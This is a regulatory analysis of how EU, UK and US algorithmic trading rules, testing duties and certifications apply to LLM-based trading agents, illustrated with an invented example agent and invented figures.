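# Adapting Algorithmic Trading Certification Rules to LLM-Based Financial Agents

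## What certification means in trading rules, and what an LLM trading agent does

Firms that use computer programs to send orders to financial markets must test those programs, limit what they can send, and sign a statement, called a certification, that the programs or the controls around them meet the rules. Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote these duties for programs that follow fixed instructions and for statistical models with numerical inputs and outputs. Some firms now want to trade with an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions step by step and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as a news search, a database query or an order interface. How well the existing duties suit such a program depends on what the firm certifies and how the agent arrives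 at an order.

### Orders, venues and trading algorithms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset, such as 500 shares in one company, usually with a worst acceptable price. A trading venue is a stock exchange or similar system that matches buyers with sellers under published rules. Only a venue's members can send orders to it directly, so most investors use a broker, a firm that passes on clients' orders for a fee. "Investment firm" is the EU's legal term for a business that provides services such as broking and portfolio management, or that trades professionally with its own money. The nearest American category is the broker-dealer, which trades for clients as a broker and for itself as a dealer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers.

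A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least part of an order, such as its price, timing or size, with little or no human involvement. An investment decision algorithm decides what to buy or sell. Once a person or another program has made that choice, an execution algorithm decides how to price, time, split and send the order. If a fund offered a million shares at once, it would drive down the price it receives, so its broker's execution algorithm splits the order into hundreds of small ones spread over the day.

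### Why firms sign for their own algorithms

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level. That September, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US futures markets, traced the start of the crash to one large seller's execution algorithm. The algorithm had 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to sell, worth about $4.1 billion. The seller had set it to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms then passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market. Others have disputed how much of the crash that one order explains. On the regulators' account, however, the algorithm followed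 its instructions exactly, and no external safeguard prevented the crash.

The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. The rule requires broker-dealers with market access to control the orders they send. The EU set out general duties for algorithmic traders in MiFID II, its 2014 directive on securities markets, and the detailed requirements in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known as RTS 6. MiFID II and RTS 6 have both applied since January 2018. The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law after it left the EU.

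Under these rules, an investment firm tests its own algorithms, and someone designated by its senior management authorises their launch. Regulators do not approve individual algorithms. The firm does need a licence to do business, and if it trades by algorithm, it must notify both its own national regulator and the regulator responsible for the trading venue. Its own regulator can then ask for details of its strategies and controls.

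EU and US certifications cover different things. In the EU, a firm certifies to the trading venue that it has tested an algorithm to avoid creating or adding to disorderly trading. It also reviews its algorithms and controls once a year, and senior management approves the resulting validation report. In the US, the chief executive of a broker-dealer certifies each year that the firm's risk controls and supervisory procedures comply with the Market Access Rule. Because this certification covers the controls around the algorithm, a chief executive could in principle sign it truthfully even if nobody at the firm could predict the algorithm's next order, as long as the limits on its orders were sound. An EU firm would find it harder to certify such an algorithm, because it has to vouch for the testing of the algorithm itself.

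Regulators check afterwards, through inspections and enforcement, but their practices have differed. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued a non-binding briefing on how to supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) explained that the briefing concentrates on areas where national practice had diverged: pre-trade controls (automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches a venue), governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. It also covers the use of AI. Firms in different member states may therefore have signed similar statements but faced quite different questions about them.

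### One trade by an LLM agent

The rest of this report uses an invented agent as its example, and all the figures about it are invented too. An EU investment firm runs the agent, and an affiliated US broker-dealer carries its American orders. The agent uses a hosted model, a language model that runs on its supplier's computers and that the supplier can change or withdraw. It trades 40 large-cap shares (shares of very big listed companies), makes 200 decisions a day and places orders averaging €50,000. Its five tools give it access to news, company filings, the firm's portfolio database, internal messages and orders.

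If every decision led to an order, the agent would send 200 × €50,000 = €10 million of orders a day, or about €250,000 in each share. Daily trading in shares of that size is commonly far greater, so a single bad order of average size would barely move the price. Repeated errors matter more. The agent makes 50,000 decisions over a year of 250 trading days, so if one in 1,000 were faulty, the firm would send about 50 faulty orders, one every five trading days, worth €2.5 million in total.

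The firm has written standing instructions that list the agent's aim, the 40 stocks it may trade, its position size limits, the things it must not do and a description of each tool. At 10:15 a scheduler starts a decision on one holding, a lift manufacturer. The program sends the model the standing instructions, the date and some notes from earlier decisions.

The model's only output is text. When that text contains a tool request in an agreed format, ordinary code outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from next. Here, the model first outputs a request for a news search, which returns a report that the lift maker has cut its profit forecast. Its next request retrieves the company's own announcement from the filings tool. The model then reasons in text that the cut affects one division, the share price has already fallen 6%, and the right response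 depends on how much the firm holds. A query to the portfolio database returns a holding of €400,000. After a few more lines of reasoning, the model outputs a request for an order to sell 1,000 shares at €50 or better.

The code passes that request to the firm's order system, where it goes through the same pre-trade controls as any other order before reaching the venue. When a confirmation comes back, the code adds it to the text. A hosted model keeps nothing from one decision to the next unless somebody supplies it again, so the program stores a short note ("sold 1,000 after forecast cut, look again after Thursday's results") and includes it next time, along with any errors it contains.

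The model can access the market only through code that the firm controls, so the firm can use that code to check, alter or refuse any request, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

### How the agent differs from a fixed-rule algorithm

A conventional program for the same job might have a rule to sell €50,000 if the price is 5% below its 20-day average and the holding exceeds €200,000. Given the same prices and holding, it produces the same order every time. The example agent may not, because a language model generates text in small pieces, typically drawing each one at random from a set of likely candidates. A second run on the lift maker's news could therefore end in a larger sale or none. Some suppliers let customers switch off the random draw, which removes most of the variation but not reliably all of it, since small rounding differences on the supplier's machines can change the choice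 between two nearly equal candidates. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence for the agent than for the conventional program. If the agent mishandles a situation one time in 50 (an invented rate), it will pass a single test of that situation 98% of the time.

The conventional program also takes in numbers from known fields, so its developer can work out which values are possible and test the extremes. The example agent takes in news stories, filings and colleagues' messages, and nobody can list every text it might receive. Some of that text may be false or confidential, and some may contain wording that the model treats as an instruction even though a stranger wrote it.

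The agent can also take many more actions than the fixed rule. A reviewer can read the fixed rule and see that it either sells €50,000 or does nothing. The agent picks its tools as it runs, so with five tools, a run of six calls can take 5⁶ = 15,625 different sequences, not counting differences in what each call contains. Most of those sequences would be harmless or pointless, but a test suite can sample only a small part of them.

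The person who has to sign the certification will probably find it hardest to deal with where the agent's behaviour comes from. The firm's staff wrote the fixed rule, or fitted a statistical model to data they chose. The example agent's behaviour depends heavily on a supplier's general-purpose training, which affects how cautious the model is, what it refuses to do, and what it has learned about particular companies. Trading models that learn from data are already hard to explain, so this is a difference of degree. But a firm that built such a model holds the file and can freeze it, which it cannot do with a hosted model.

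Firms admit that they know less about AI systems from outside suppliers than about those they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. In the survey, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, and 24% claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. For the outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers nonetheless provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

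### How far firms and customers use such agents in late 2026

That survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), is also the best evidence on how much freedom financial firms give their agents. It drew 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The agents mostly advise humans, but 46% of firms had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades or expected to within the coming year.

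The example agent would belong with the 2%. The sample is small, though, and the firms reported on themselves. The sample also mixes insurers and retail banks with trading firms, so a survey of trading desks alone might produce a higher figure.

Other evidence supports this. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% of the 131 asset managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer in February and March 2026 had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, mostly to automate work or assist staff. Nearly half the capital-markets firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, had generative AI in production. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that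 do not let AI decide trades by itself. Several of these firms have used conventional trading algorithms for many years, so the refusal presumably concerns the newer systems. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that the three firms are expanding their use of AI in research and operations while warning against relying on it too much.

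*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents at UBS can execute trades and transfer money once a financial adviser has approved the transaction. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. JPMorgan published a research note in July on eight agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, that sort market conditions into four types and shift money between assets accordingly. In tests on about two decades of past data, all eight beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjustment for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence about live trading, because models trained on text from those decades may have learned how events turned out.

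Parsons (2026) reports in *Next-gen FX* that banks in currency trading use Claude and similar models to help build bots that answer clients' requests for prices. Such a bot is not necessarily an LLM agent, because the finished program may follow fixed rules if the model only helped write its code.

Many traders doubt that the remaining step will come soon. Those quoted in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) point to the risk of a rogue agent and the value of relationships between people. Their jobs depend on the answer, but their employers' caution in the surveys supports their view for now. Regulators seem to expect more movement. The FCA's *Mills Review* describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), a note from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, lists trade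 execution among the types of agent that the industry is beginning to explore.

Retail customers are further along in using trading agents than most professionals. At the end of September 2026, the US broker Robinhood began offering them to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer chooses an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English. The instructions can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford shares, or they can set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. Technical users had been able to connect their own agents since May, and more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts to do so. eToro, Public and Coinbase allow similar connections.

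Robinhood also says that agents transact on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 transactions a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the count probably includes price checks and other requests as well as trades. The company gives each agent a separate account and lets the customer cap how much it can trade at a time. Customers don't have to approve each trade, so they can already let an agent trade alone, which UBS does not allow its advisers' agents to do.

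## Deciding which rules apply to an agent

Under EU law, a firm can be trading by algorithm even if a person approves each of its agent's trades, because the legal test is whether a program set any part of the order. A firm that plans to use an agent therefore has to check what the agent's output contains and what happens to it next.

### The EU definition

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that firms use only to route orders to venues, to process orders without setting any parameter, to confirm orders or to process completed trades. The consolidated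 text shows no change to this wording since 2014. The FCA's glossary entry for *algorithmic trading* gives an almost identical UK definition.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets the definition broadly. A program meets it by setting just one parameter, for any purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. When the example agent requested the sale of 1,000 shares in the lift manufacturer at €50 or better, it had decided whether to trade, how many shares to sell and the worst acceptable price, any one of which would have been enough to meet the definition.

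Some automated trading still falls outside the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which fills in details of MiFID II, excludes spot currency contracts (ordinary exchanges of one currency for another, usually settled within two days) from the "financial instruments" that the directive covers. A bank's bot that quotes prices only for these contracts is therefore not engaged in algorithmic trading in the legal sense, even if a language model runs it. The law firm CMS also notes in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the related duties concern instruments traded on venues and the orders that firms send to those venues.

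MiFID II imposes extra duties on a narrower category, high-frequency trading. One condition for this category is a high message rate, which the Commission set at an average of two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Over an 8.5-hour trading day, four a second comes to 122,400 messages. The example agent sends at most 200 orders a day, so it would stay far below the threshold even if it amended each order ten times.

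Most professional trading firms already use algorithms somewhere, and ESMA describes trading without them as an exception. A firm that uses them has to comply with RTS 6 and must decide whether the new agent is another algorithm to test, record and answer for.

### Why a person's approval does not take the firm out of scope

ESMA rejects the argument that a firm goes beyond "limited or no human intervention" by having a trader approve every order, because a program has already determined the order's parameters by the time the trader approves it. In ESMA's view, the firm is outside the definition only if people determine all of the parameters.

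The binding law mostly supports this broad reading. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's 2017/565 regulation, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage, from initiating an order to executing it, "according to pre-determined parameters". Even when a trader approves the finished order, a system has still made decisions while generating it. The broad reading also fits the purpose of the rules, which is to manage the risk that a program gets a price or quantity wrong. If the trader misses the mistake, the faulty order still reaches the market.

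ESMA's reading is problematic because it gives the words about human intervention little effect. A trader who spends ten minutes checking a draft order against the company's announcement does much more than one who clicks "approve" at once, yet both traders' firms are in scope. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note on the briefing, warns that the interpretation could cover seemingly basic automated order processing even where a person has to authorise the orders. The briefing is not binding, so a firm could argue for a narrower reading, but ESMA has already told its supervisors to reject that argument.

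It is also unclear whether Article 18 covers an LLM agent. A fixed-rule program plainly decides according to pre-determined parameters, such as a 5% fall in price. The example agent reasons in text about a news story, and nobody has specified in advance how it should weigh a forecast cut in one division. A lawyer could therefore argue that the agent falls outside Article 18.

That argument would probably fail. The 40 shares, the position limits and the standing instructions are all parameters the firm sets in advance. The phrase appears only in the Commission's more detailed regulation, and the directive's own definition has no such condition. ESMA also lists machine-learning strategies among its examples of algorithmic trading. Accepting the argument would also have the perverse result that a program would escape the rules by being harder to predict.

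### Where informing a trader ends

A firm can stay outside the definition by using the agent only as a source of information. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a short published answer, says a program that only informs a trader of an investment opportunity is not engaged in algorithmic trading, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. The 2026 briefing repeats this answer on the grounds that such a program determines none of the order's parameters.

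Suppose the firm removes the example agent's order tool and has it send messages to a trader instead. One message reports the lift manufacturer's forecast cut and the size of the firm's holding. The trader decides whether to sell, how many shares and at what price, then types in the order. The agent is now a research tool, and the firm's use of it is outside the algorithmic trading rules.

If the message ends with "sell 1,000 shares at €50 or better", the position is less clear, because the trader still types in the order but may only be copying it. If traders often reject or change the agent's suggestions, that is good evidence that people are making the decisions, but a supervisor could reasonably conclude that the agent is setting the parameters if traders copy nearly all of them. One trader handling the example agent's 200 decisions in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each,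 including the typing. The firm would struggle to show that the trader had made an independent judgement every time, particularly as a language model can supply a fluent reason for any trade it suggests.

A firm whose trading does not involve algorithms avoids the detailed requirements of RTS 6, but in its briefing, ESMA still expects the firm to have mechanisms against erroneous orders, such as price limits and maximum order values. ESMA bases this on the general duties in MiFID II to manage risk and keep services running.

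### Decision algorithms, execution algorithms and the testing exemption

RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), treats investment decision algorithms and execution algorithms differently. Its explanatory introduction (Recital 5) bases the distinction on their potential effect on orderly markets. An execution algorithm can flood a venue with orders by itself, whereas a decision algorithm with no connection to the venue cannot.

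The example agent does both jobs in one run. It decides to reduce the holding in the lift manufacturer, which is an investment decision, and then sets a price limit and submits the order, which is execution. A firm could separate the two by having the agent output only an instruction such as "reduce this holding by €50,000", which a conventional execution algorithm would then carry out. The firm would still have to test the agent, but it could test the execution algorithm by ordinary means.

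According to Recital 6, the exemption from testing covers only "pure investment decision algorithms" whose orders people execute by non-automated means. Article 5(6), the operative provision, is less precise. It applies paragraphs 2 to 5 of Article 5 only to algorithms "leading to order execution". Read literally, those words could include an algorithm whose recommendations a trader later types in, since these also lead to executed orders. They could also be read to exempt every decision algorithm that leaves execution to another program. Recitals do not override the articles of an EU regulation, but they help to interpret them, and Recital 6 points to a position between those two readings.

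A firm whose agent writes recommendations for a person to execute by hand can therefore claim the exemption even if a supervisor decides that the agent determines the parameters, which would make the firm's trading algorithmic. The exemption probably does not cover an agent that drafts an order for a trader to approve with a click. The click is human intervention, but software then sends the order, so the means of execution are still automated.

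An agent's exemption removes only some of the firm's duties. The firm does not need formal authorisation to launch the agent, and the specific testing aims in Article 5(4), such as ensuring that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, do not apply. But Article 5(1) still requires the firm to establish methods for developing and testing its algorithms, and Article 5(7) still requires it to keep records of material changes to its software. The firm must also still set limits before deployment and carry out an annual self-assessment.

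### When an execution algorithm acts on the agent's output

Many traders give large orders to an execution algorithm, which can bring a research tool's user back into the regime. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), another published answer, confirmed that automatically splitting an order or redirecting its unfilled part to another venue is algorithmic trading, whereas choosing a venue and sending the order there unchanged is not.

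If the agent's signal goes straight to an execution algorithm, the firm has to treat the agent as part of its algorithmic trading. ESMA expressly includes machine-learning strategies that influence an execution algorithm without executing orders themselves. The exemption does not apply because execution is automated, so the firm has to test both the agent and the program that places the orders.

A trader may instead read the agent's message, choose the shares and quantity independently, and hand the order to the firm's execution algorithm. The trade is algorithmic because the execution algorithm splits the order and sets the timing and size of each part. Whether the agent is also a trading algorithm is less certain. It has determined no parameter of the order, so the sensible answer is that only the execution algorithm needs testing. But ESMA's 2017 answer excludes information tools only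 where the execution is not algorithmic. A cautious firm would therefore record who chose the shares and quantity, so that it could show the agent had not.

The order may also go to an outside broker. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm is not an algorithmic trader just because the second firm uses algorithms. This does not apply to a firm whose own agent generated the order. ESMA's 2026 briefing treats a firm that executes an order initiated by someone else's algorithm as trading by algorithm too, and when both firms trade by algorithm, both must comply with RTS 6.

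ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) says that firms using third-party systems remain ultimately responsible for compliance, so a firm that buys its agent from a supplier is still responsible. If the company that built the agent is outside the EU and has no licence there, the EU firm is solely responsible.

### Whether an agent is an "algorithm" with a "strategy"

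ESMA's briefing also defines the algorithms and strategies that firms have to test. An algorithm is a "computerised set of instructions or rules" that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, and it must be testable and controllable. A strategy is decision logic that uses one or more algorithms to pursue "a defined trading objective". It must result in observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from the firm's other strategies.

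A language model is an awkward fit for "instructions or rules", because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. But ESMA clearly means to include such systems, since it gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example of a change that may call for a new test. The more practical problem is deciding where the algorithm begins and ends. The firm would do best to include everything that determines the orders, which means the particular version of the model together with the firm's standing instructions, tools, stored notes and surrounding code. The hosted model alone is a poor candidate, because other customers may be using the same model to summarise contracts.

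The definition of algorithmic trading in MiFID II does not mention testability, so a firm whose agent cannot be tested is still trading by algorithm. If the firm argued that its agent was untestable and therefore not an algorithm, it would only be admitting that it could not test the algorithm it uses.

ESMA does not say how much certainty "testable" demands. The example agent fails if the same inputs must always produce the same order, but it can pass if it is enough for the firm to run it many times and measure how often it goes wrong. ESMA's guidance on pre-trade controls suggests the second reading. Macfarlanes reports that ESMA asks firms to consider whether their trading signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic technology, and that it names generative AI. That request would make little sense if ESMA thought non-deterministic systems could never qualify.

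The requirement that supervisors can tell strategies apart may be harder to apply. An agent told to "improve returns within these limits" could buy on good news on Monday, bet on a price reversal on Tuesday and rebalance the portfolio on Wednesday. If one of those trades disrupts the market, the supervisor needs to know which strategy produced that trade. ESMA warns against treating many strategies as one or claiming to have thousands.

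The firm can reduce the problem by giving each agent one narrow objective, such as reacting to company news or rebalancing. The firm's code can then label every order with the agent's objective and version. The label records only what the firm told the agent to do, so the firm still has to compare the trades with the objective to find out whether the agent did it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies alongside the trading rules. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions. An LLM agent clearly meets that definition, and many conventional trading models that learn from data probably do too. The Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for certain others and sets few rules for the rest.

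The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading. This follows from the Act's concern with health, safety and fundamental rights, because an unfair loan refusal harms an identifiable person, while a badly priced share order mainly harms the firm and the market. ESMA's briefing confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, but notes that the list is reviewed annually. An agent meant to deal directly with people, such as one that takes instructions from retail customers, may still come under the transparency rules, which ensure that people know they are dealing with AI.

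The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing this position. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended two of the Act's annexes and added a new one, but left the list in Annex III unchanged. It also postponed the duties for uses on that list to 2 December 2027. The new annex includes "agentic AI" in a set of codes that describe which systems an assessment body is competent to examine, but these codes impose no duties on firms that use agents.

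One amended duty in the AI Act applies to a trading firm whatever the level of risk, because all companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty is much less demanding than RTS 6. For the example agent, the AI Act therefore adds little to the trading rules, which contain nearly all the substantive duties.

### How the United States differs

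Whether an agent counts as an algorithm matters less for an American broker-dealer. Its duty to control orders under the Market Access Rule is the same whether a trader, a fixed-rule program or an LLM agent chose them. FINRA's supervision rule likewise requires member firms to supervise their staff and business, whatever software they use. Calling the agent a research assistant would not remove either duty. The affiliated broker-dealer has to control the American orders it sends even though the EU firm runs the example agent.

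In the US, the definition determines which individuals must register. FINRA requires people at member firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. FINRA explained when it introduced the rule that the requirement did not cover programs that only generate trading ideas and cannot turn them into orders. ESMA draws a similar line, but in the EU it determines whether the firm must treat the program as a trading algorithm. FINRA had people who write code in mind, but a person who rewrites an agent's standing instructions in plain English could change its trading just as much.

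### Five common set-ups

The table applies these rules to shares traded on a venue. In the first four rows, a licensed firm uses the agent. The UK shares the EU's definition, but ESMA's interpretation does not bind the FCA. Trading alone does not make any of these uses high-risk under the AI Act.

| Set-up | EU and UK algorithmic trading rules | Testing under Article 5 of RTS 6 | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
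| Research assistant: reports news and ideas; a person sets every parameter and enters the order by hand | Outside the definition; general duties to prevent erroneous orders remain | None | Market access controls on the order; supervision; no trader registration for designing the tool |
| Order drafter: fills in the share, quantity and price; a person approves | Inside, despite the approval | Full testing if software sends the approved order; partial exemption if a person executes it by hand | Market access controls; supervision; registration of designers may depend on whether the system can generate orders itself |
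| Execution chooser: a person picks the share and total quantity; the agent decides how and when to trade | Inside, as an execution algorithm | Full testing | Market access controls; supervision; registration of the main designers |
| Autonomous trader: decides and submits orders alone, like the example agent | Inside, as both a decision and an execution algorithm | Full testing | Market access controls; supervision; registration of the main designers |
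| Customer's own agent: sends orders through the customer's broker | A private customer normally has no RTS 6 duties; on ESMA's reading, the broker answers for orders that the agent initiates, with further duties if it provides direct electronic access | Responsibility falls on the broker, even though it did not build the agent | The broker's market access controls and supervision; no registration for the customer |

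## Clearing an algorithm for launch in the EU and the UK

Because the example agent chooses and submits its own orders, its firm has to complete the full launch procedure in RTS 6. The European Commission wrote that procedure for trading algorithms in general, so the steps are the same as for a fixed-rule program. The firm also has to give the trading venue a certificate under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion regulation for venues usually called RTS 7.

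The table lists the steps in roughly the order a firm would take them. The two regulations do not specify the form of most records, so the last column shows the records a firm would ordinarily keep.

| Step | Who acts | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Set up responsibilities and approval procedures (RTS 6, Article 1) | The firm's management | Governance policy |
| Establish methods for development and testing (Article 5) | The firm, usually its developers with risk and compliance staff | Written test methods |
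| Test the algorithm away from live trading (Article 7) | The firm, even if it borrows someone else's test system | Test results |
| Check that the algorithm works with the venue's system (Article 6) | The firm, using the venue's facilities if it is a member | Conformance report from the venue |
| Certify testing against disorderly trading (RTS 7, Article 10) | The venue's member | Certificate, with an explanation of the testing |
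| Set limits for the launch (RTS 6, Article 8) | The firm | Schedule of limits |
| Authorise the launch (Article 5) | A person designated by senior management | Signed authorisation |
| Stress-test systems and controls every year (Article 10) | The firm | Stress test results |
| Review and validate everything every year (Article 9) | Risk management drafts, internal audit checks, senior management approves | Validation report |

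### Responsibilities and test methods

Article 1 requires a formal governance arrangement that sets out who is responsible for each algorithm and how the firm approves its development, launch and updates. Staff must be able to get instructions quickly when a problem arises. The firm must also keep its trading desks separate from risk control and compliance, so that a trader cannot conceal unauthorised trades. A small firm can meet these requirements with fewer people and committees than a large bank, because they depend on the nature, scale and complexity of the business.

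The firm then decides how it will develop and test the algorithm. Under Article 5, its methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, complies with RTS 6 and with the rules and systems of each venue, and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary.

A tester can recognise unintended behaviour only if the firm has recorded what it intends. If the example agent's written aim were to react to company news, a tester could not tell from that whether selling the whole €400,000 holding in the lift manufacturer after one forecast cut was a fault. The sale would clearly be a failure if the firm had also written that the agent may sell no more than a quarter of a holding on a single report (an invented rule).

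Read strictly, Article 5 requires more than testing can deliver, since no set of tests can ensure that a complicated program never misbehaves. ESMA is more practical and accepts that the scope and intensity of testing should depend on the business, with more extensive tests for highly complex trading. It also expects firms to document their methods and authorisations well enough for a supervisor to assess compliance from the documents, so a firm with good tests but poor records would struggle to defend a launch.

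RTS 6 does not specify the rank of the person who authorises the launch or require that person to be independent of the trading desk. A firm could designate the head of the desk that will use the agent, but it would then depend on its risk and compliance staff to object to the launch. Article 3 gives those staff the authority to challenge trading that causes disorder or raises suspicions of market abuse. The article does not mention a veto over launches, so a firm that wants one has to write it into its own procedures.

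### Testing away from the market and with the venue

Most of the testing has to take place in an environment separate from live trading. Article 7 defines the live environment to include order routing, market data, risk controls and the databases that the trading systems depend on. For the example agent, the firm would need a test copy of the portfolio database and an order tool connected to a simulated market. Otherwise a test could change real records or send a real order.

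The firm can build this environment itself or use one provided by a venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it direct electronic access. Either way, the firm remains fully responsible for the testing.

Conformance testing more narrowly checks that the algorithm communicates correctly with the venue's system. RTS 7 requires the test to cover whether the algorithm can submit, change and cancel orders properly, process market data, and cope with events such as a lost data feed or a suspended share. A member runs these tests before launching or materially updating an algorithm, and again when the venue materially changes its own system. A firm that uses a broker's direct market access tests against the broker's system.

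Members must use the venue's own facilities for conformance testing, and the venue reports the results only to the firm concerned. Passing does not show that the algorithm trades sensibly, because a correctly formatted order can still sell ten times too many shares. For the example agent, these tests mainly check the ordinary code that sends orders and barely test the language model.

### The certificate to the trading venue

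Article 10 of RTS 7 is the closest EU law comes to certifying an individual algorithm. A venue must have each member certify that its algorithms "have been tested to avoid contributing to or creating disorderly trading conditions". The member must test before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm or strategy, and must explain how it tested. The quoted wording is final, and the UK's version, in *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, is the same.

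The member therefore certifies that it tested the algorithm with the aim of avoiding market disruption. It does not promise that the algorithm will never disrupt the market, or even that it passed every test. A firm that launched an algorithm after a serious test failure would probably breach Article 5 of RTS 6, but the failure would not be apparent from the certificate alone.

In Recital 13 of RTS 7, the European Commission explains that venues can accept a member's certificate as a sufficient guarantee and need not validate the means of testing or its outcome. A venue has to offer its members a suitable test environment, either test symbols (dummy instruments) or a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions, but members may test elsewhere. The venue therefore sees whether a member's order messages work, though it may have to rely on the member's declaration that the algorithm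 will behave properly in a market crash.

This division of labour is defensible, because a venue would need a large staff to assess every member's algorithms, and members would be reluctant to show the venue their strategies. The drawback is that perhaps nobody outside the firm examines the tests before launch.

Venues carry out a risk-based assessment of their members once a year, can ask any member about its organisation and trading controls, and can suspend or expel a member that breaks the conditions of access. Those conditions must cover conformance testing, trading controls and staff qualifications, among other things. They do not have to cover the quality of the tests behind the certificate, though a venue could add that requirement.

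RTS 7 does not prescribe a form for the certificate, specify who signs it, or set a minimum level of detail for the explanation. For the example agent, the firm might state that it replayed ten days of severe price falls in a simulator, ran each day 20 times because the agent's orders can vary, and checked that those orders never exceeded 1% of trading in any share (these figures are invented). The firm could instead write only "simulation in our own test environment", which also names a means of testing but gives the venue almost nothing to question.

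A firm launching an algorithm on three venues has to meet each venue's requirements. A firm that trades through a broker may not have to certify anything to the venue, but the broker, which is the venue's member, would have good reason to ask the firm for the same assurance.

### First trades under tight limits

Before deployment, Article 8 of RTS 6 requires the firm to limit:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
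- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions its strategy can build up
- the number of venues it sends orders to.

According to Recital 7, the firm should set these limits cautiously and monitor the algorithm more intensively than usual, even if the algorithm has already succeeded on another venue. RTS 6 gives no figures and does not specify how long the cautious period should last.

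Suppose the firm starts the example agent with five of its 40 shares on one venue. The firm limits the agent to 40 orders a day of at most €10,000 each, and to a position of at most €50,000 in each share. (These limits are invented.) The agent can then send at most €400,000 of orders a day, 4% of the €10 million it could send at full scale, and its total position cannot exceed €250,000.

Such limits reduce the possible damage, but also how much the firm can learn. At 40 orders a day, the agent sends 800 orders in 20 trading days. If one order in 1,000 is faulty and the faults are independent, there is a 45% chance that none of the 800 is faulty (0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). At full scale, the same agent would send a faulty order about every five trading days. The firm would do better to raise the limits in stages than to remove them after one month without a faulty order.

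### The annual review and stress tests

Once a year, the firm reviews all its trading algorithms, governance, business continuity arrangements and overall compliance with the algorithmic trading duties in MiFID II. Under Article 9, the risk management function is responsible for the validation report, with help from technical staff, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The firm must remedy them.

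ESMA expects the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether the firm considers itself compliant with each, and give a clear rationale for its overall conclusion. ESMA also explains that the criteria in Annex I only help a firm assess the nature, scale and complexity of its business and are not standards to meet, even though Article 9 calls for an analysis of "compliance with the criteria". Supervisors should also check how the self-assessment deals with any use of AI.

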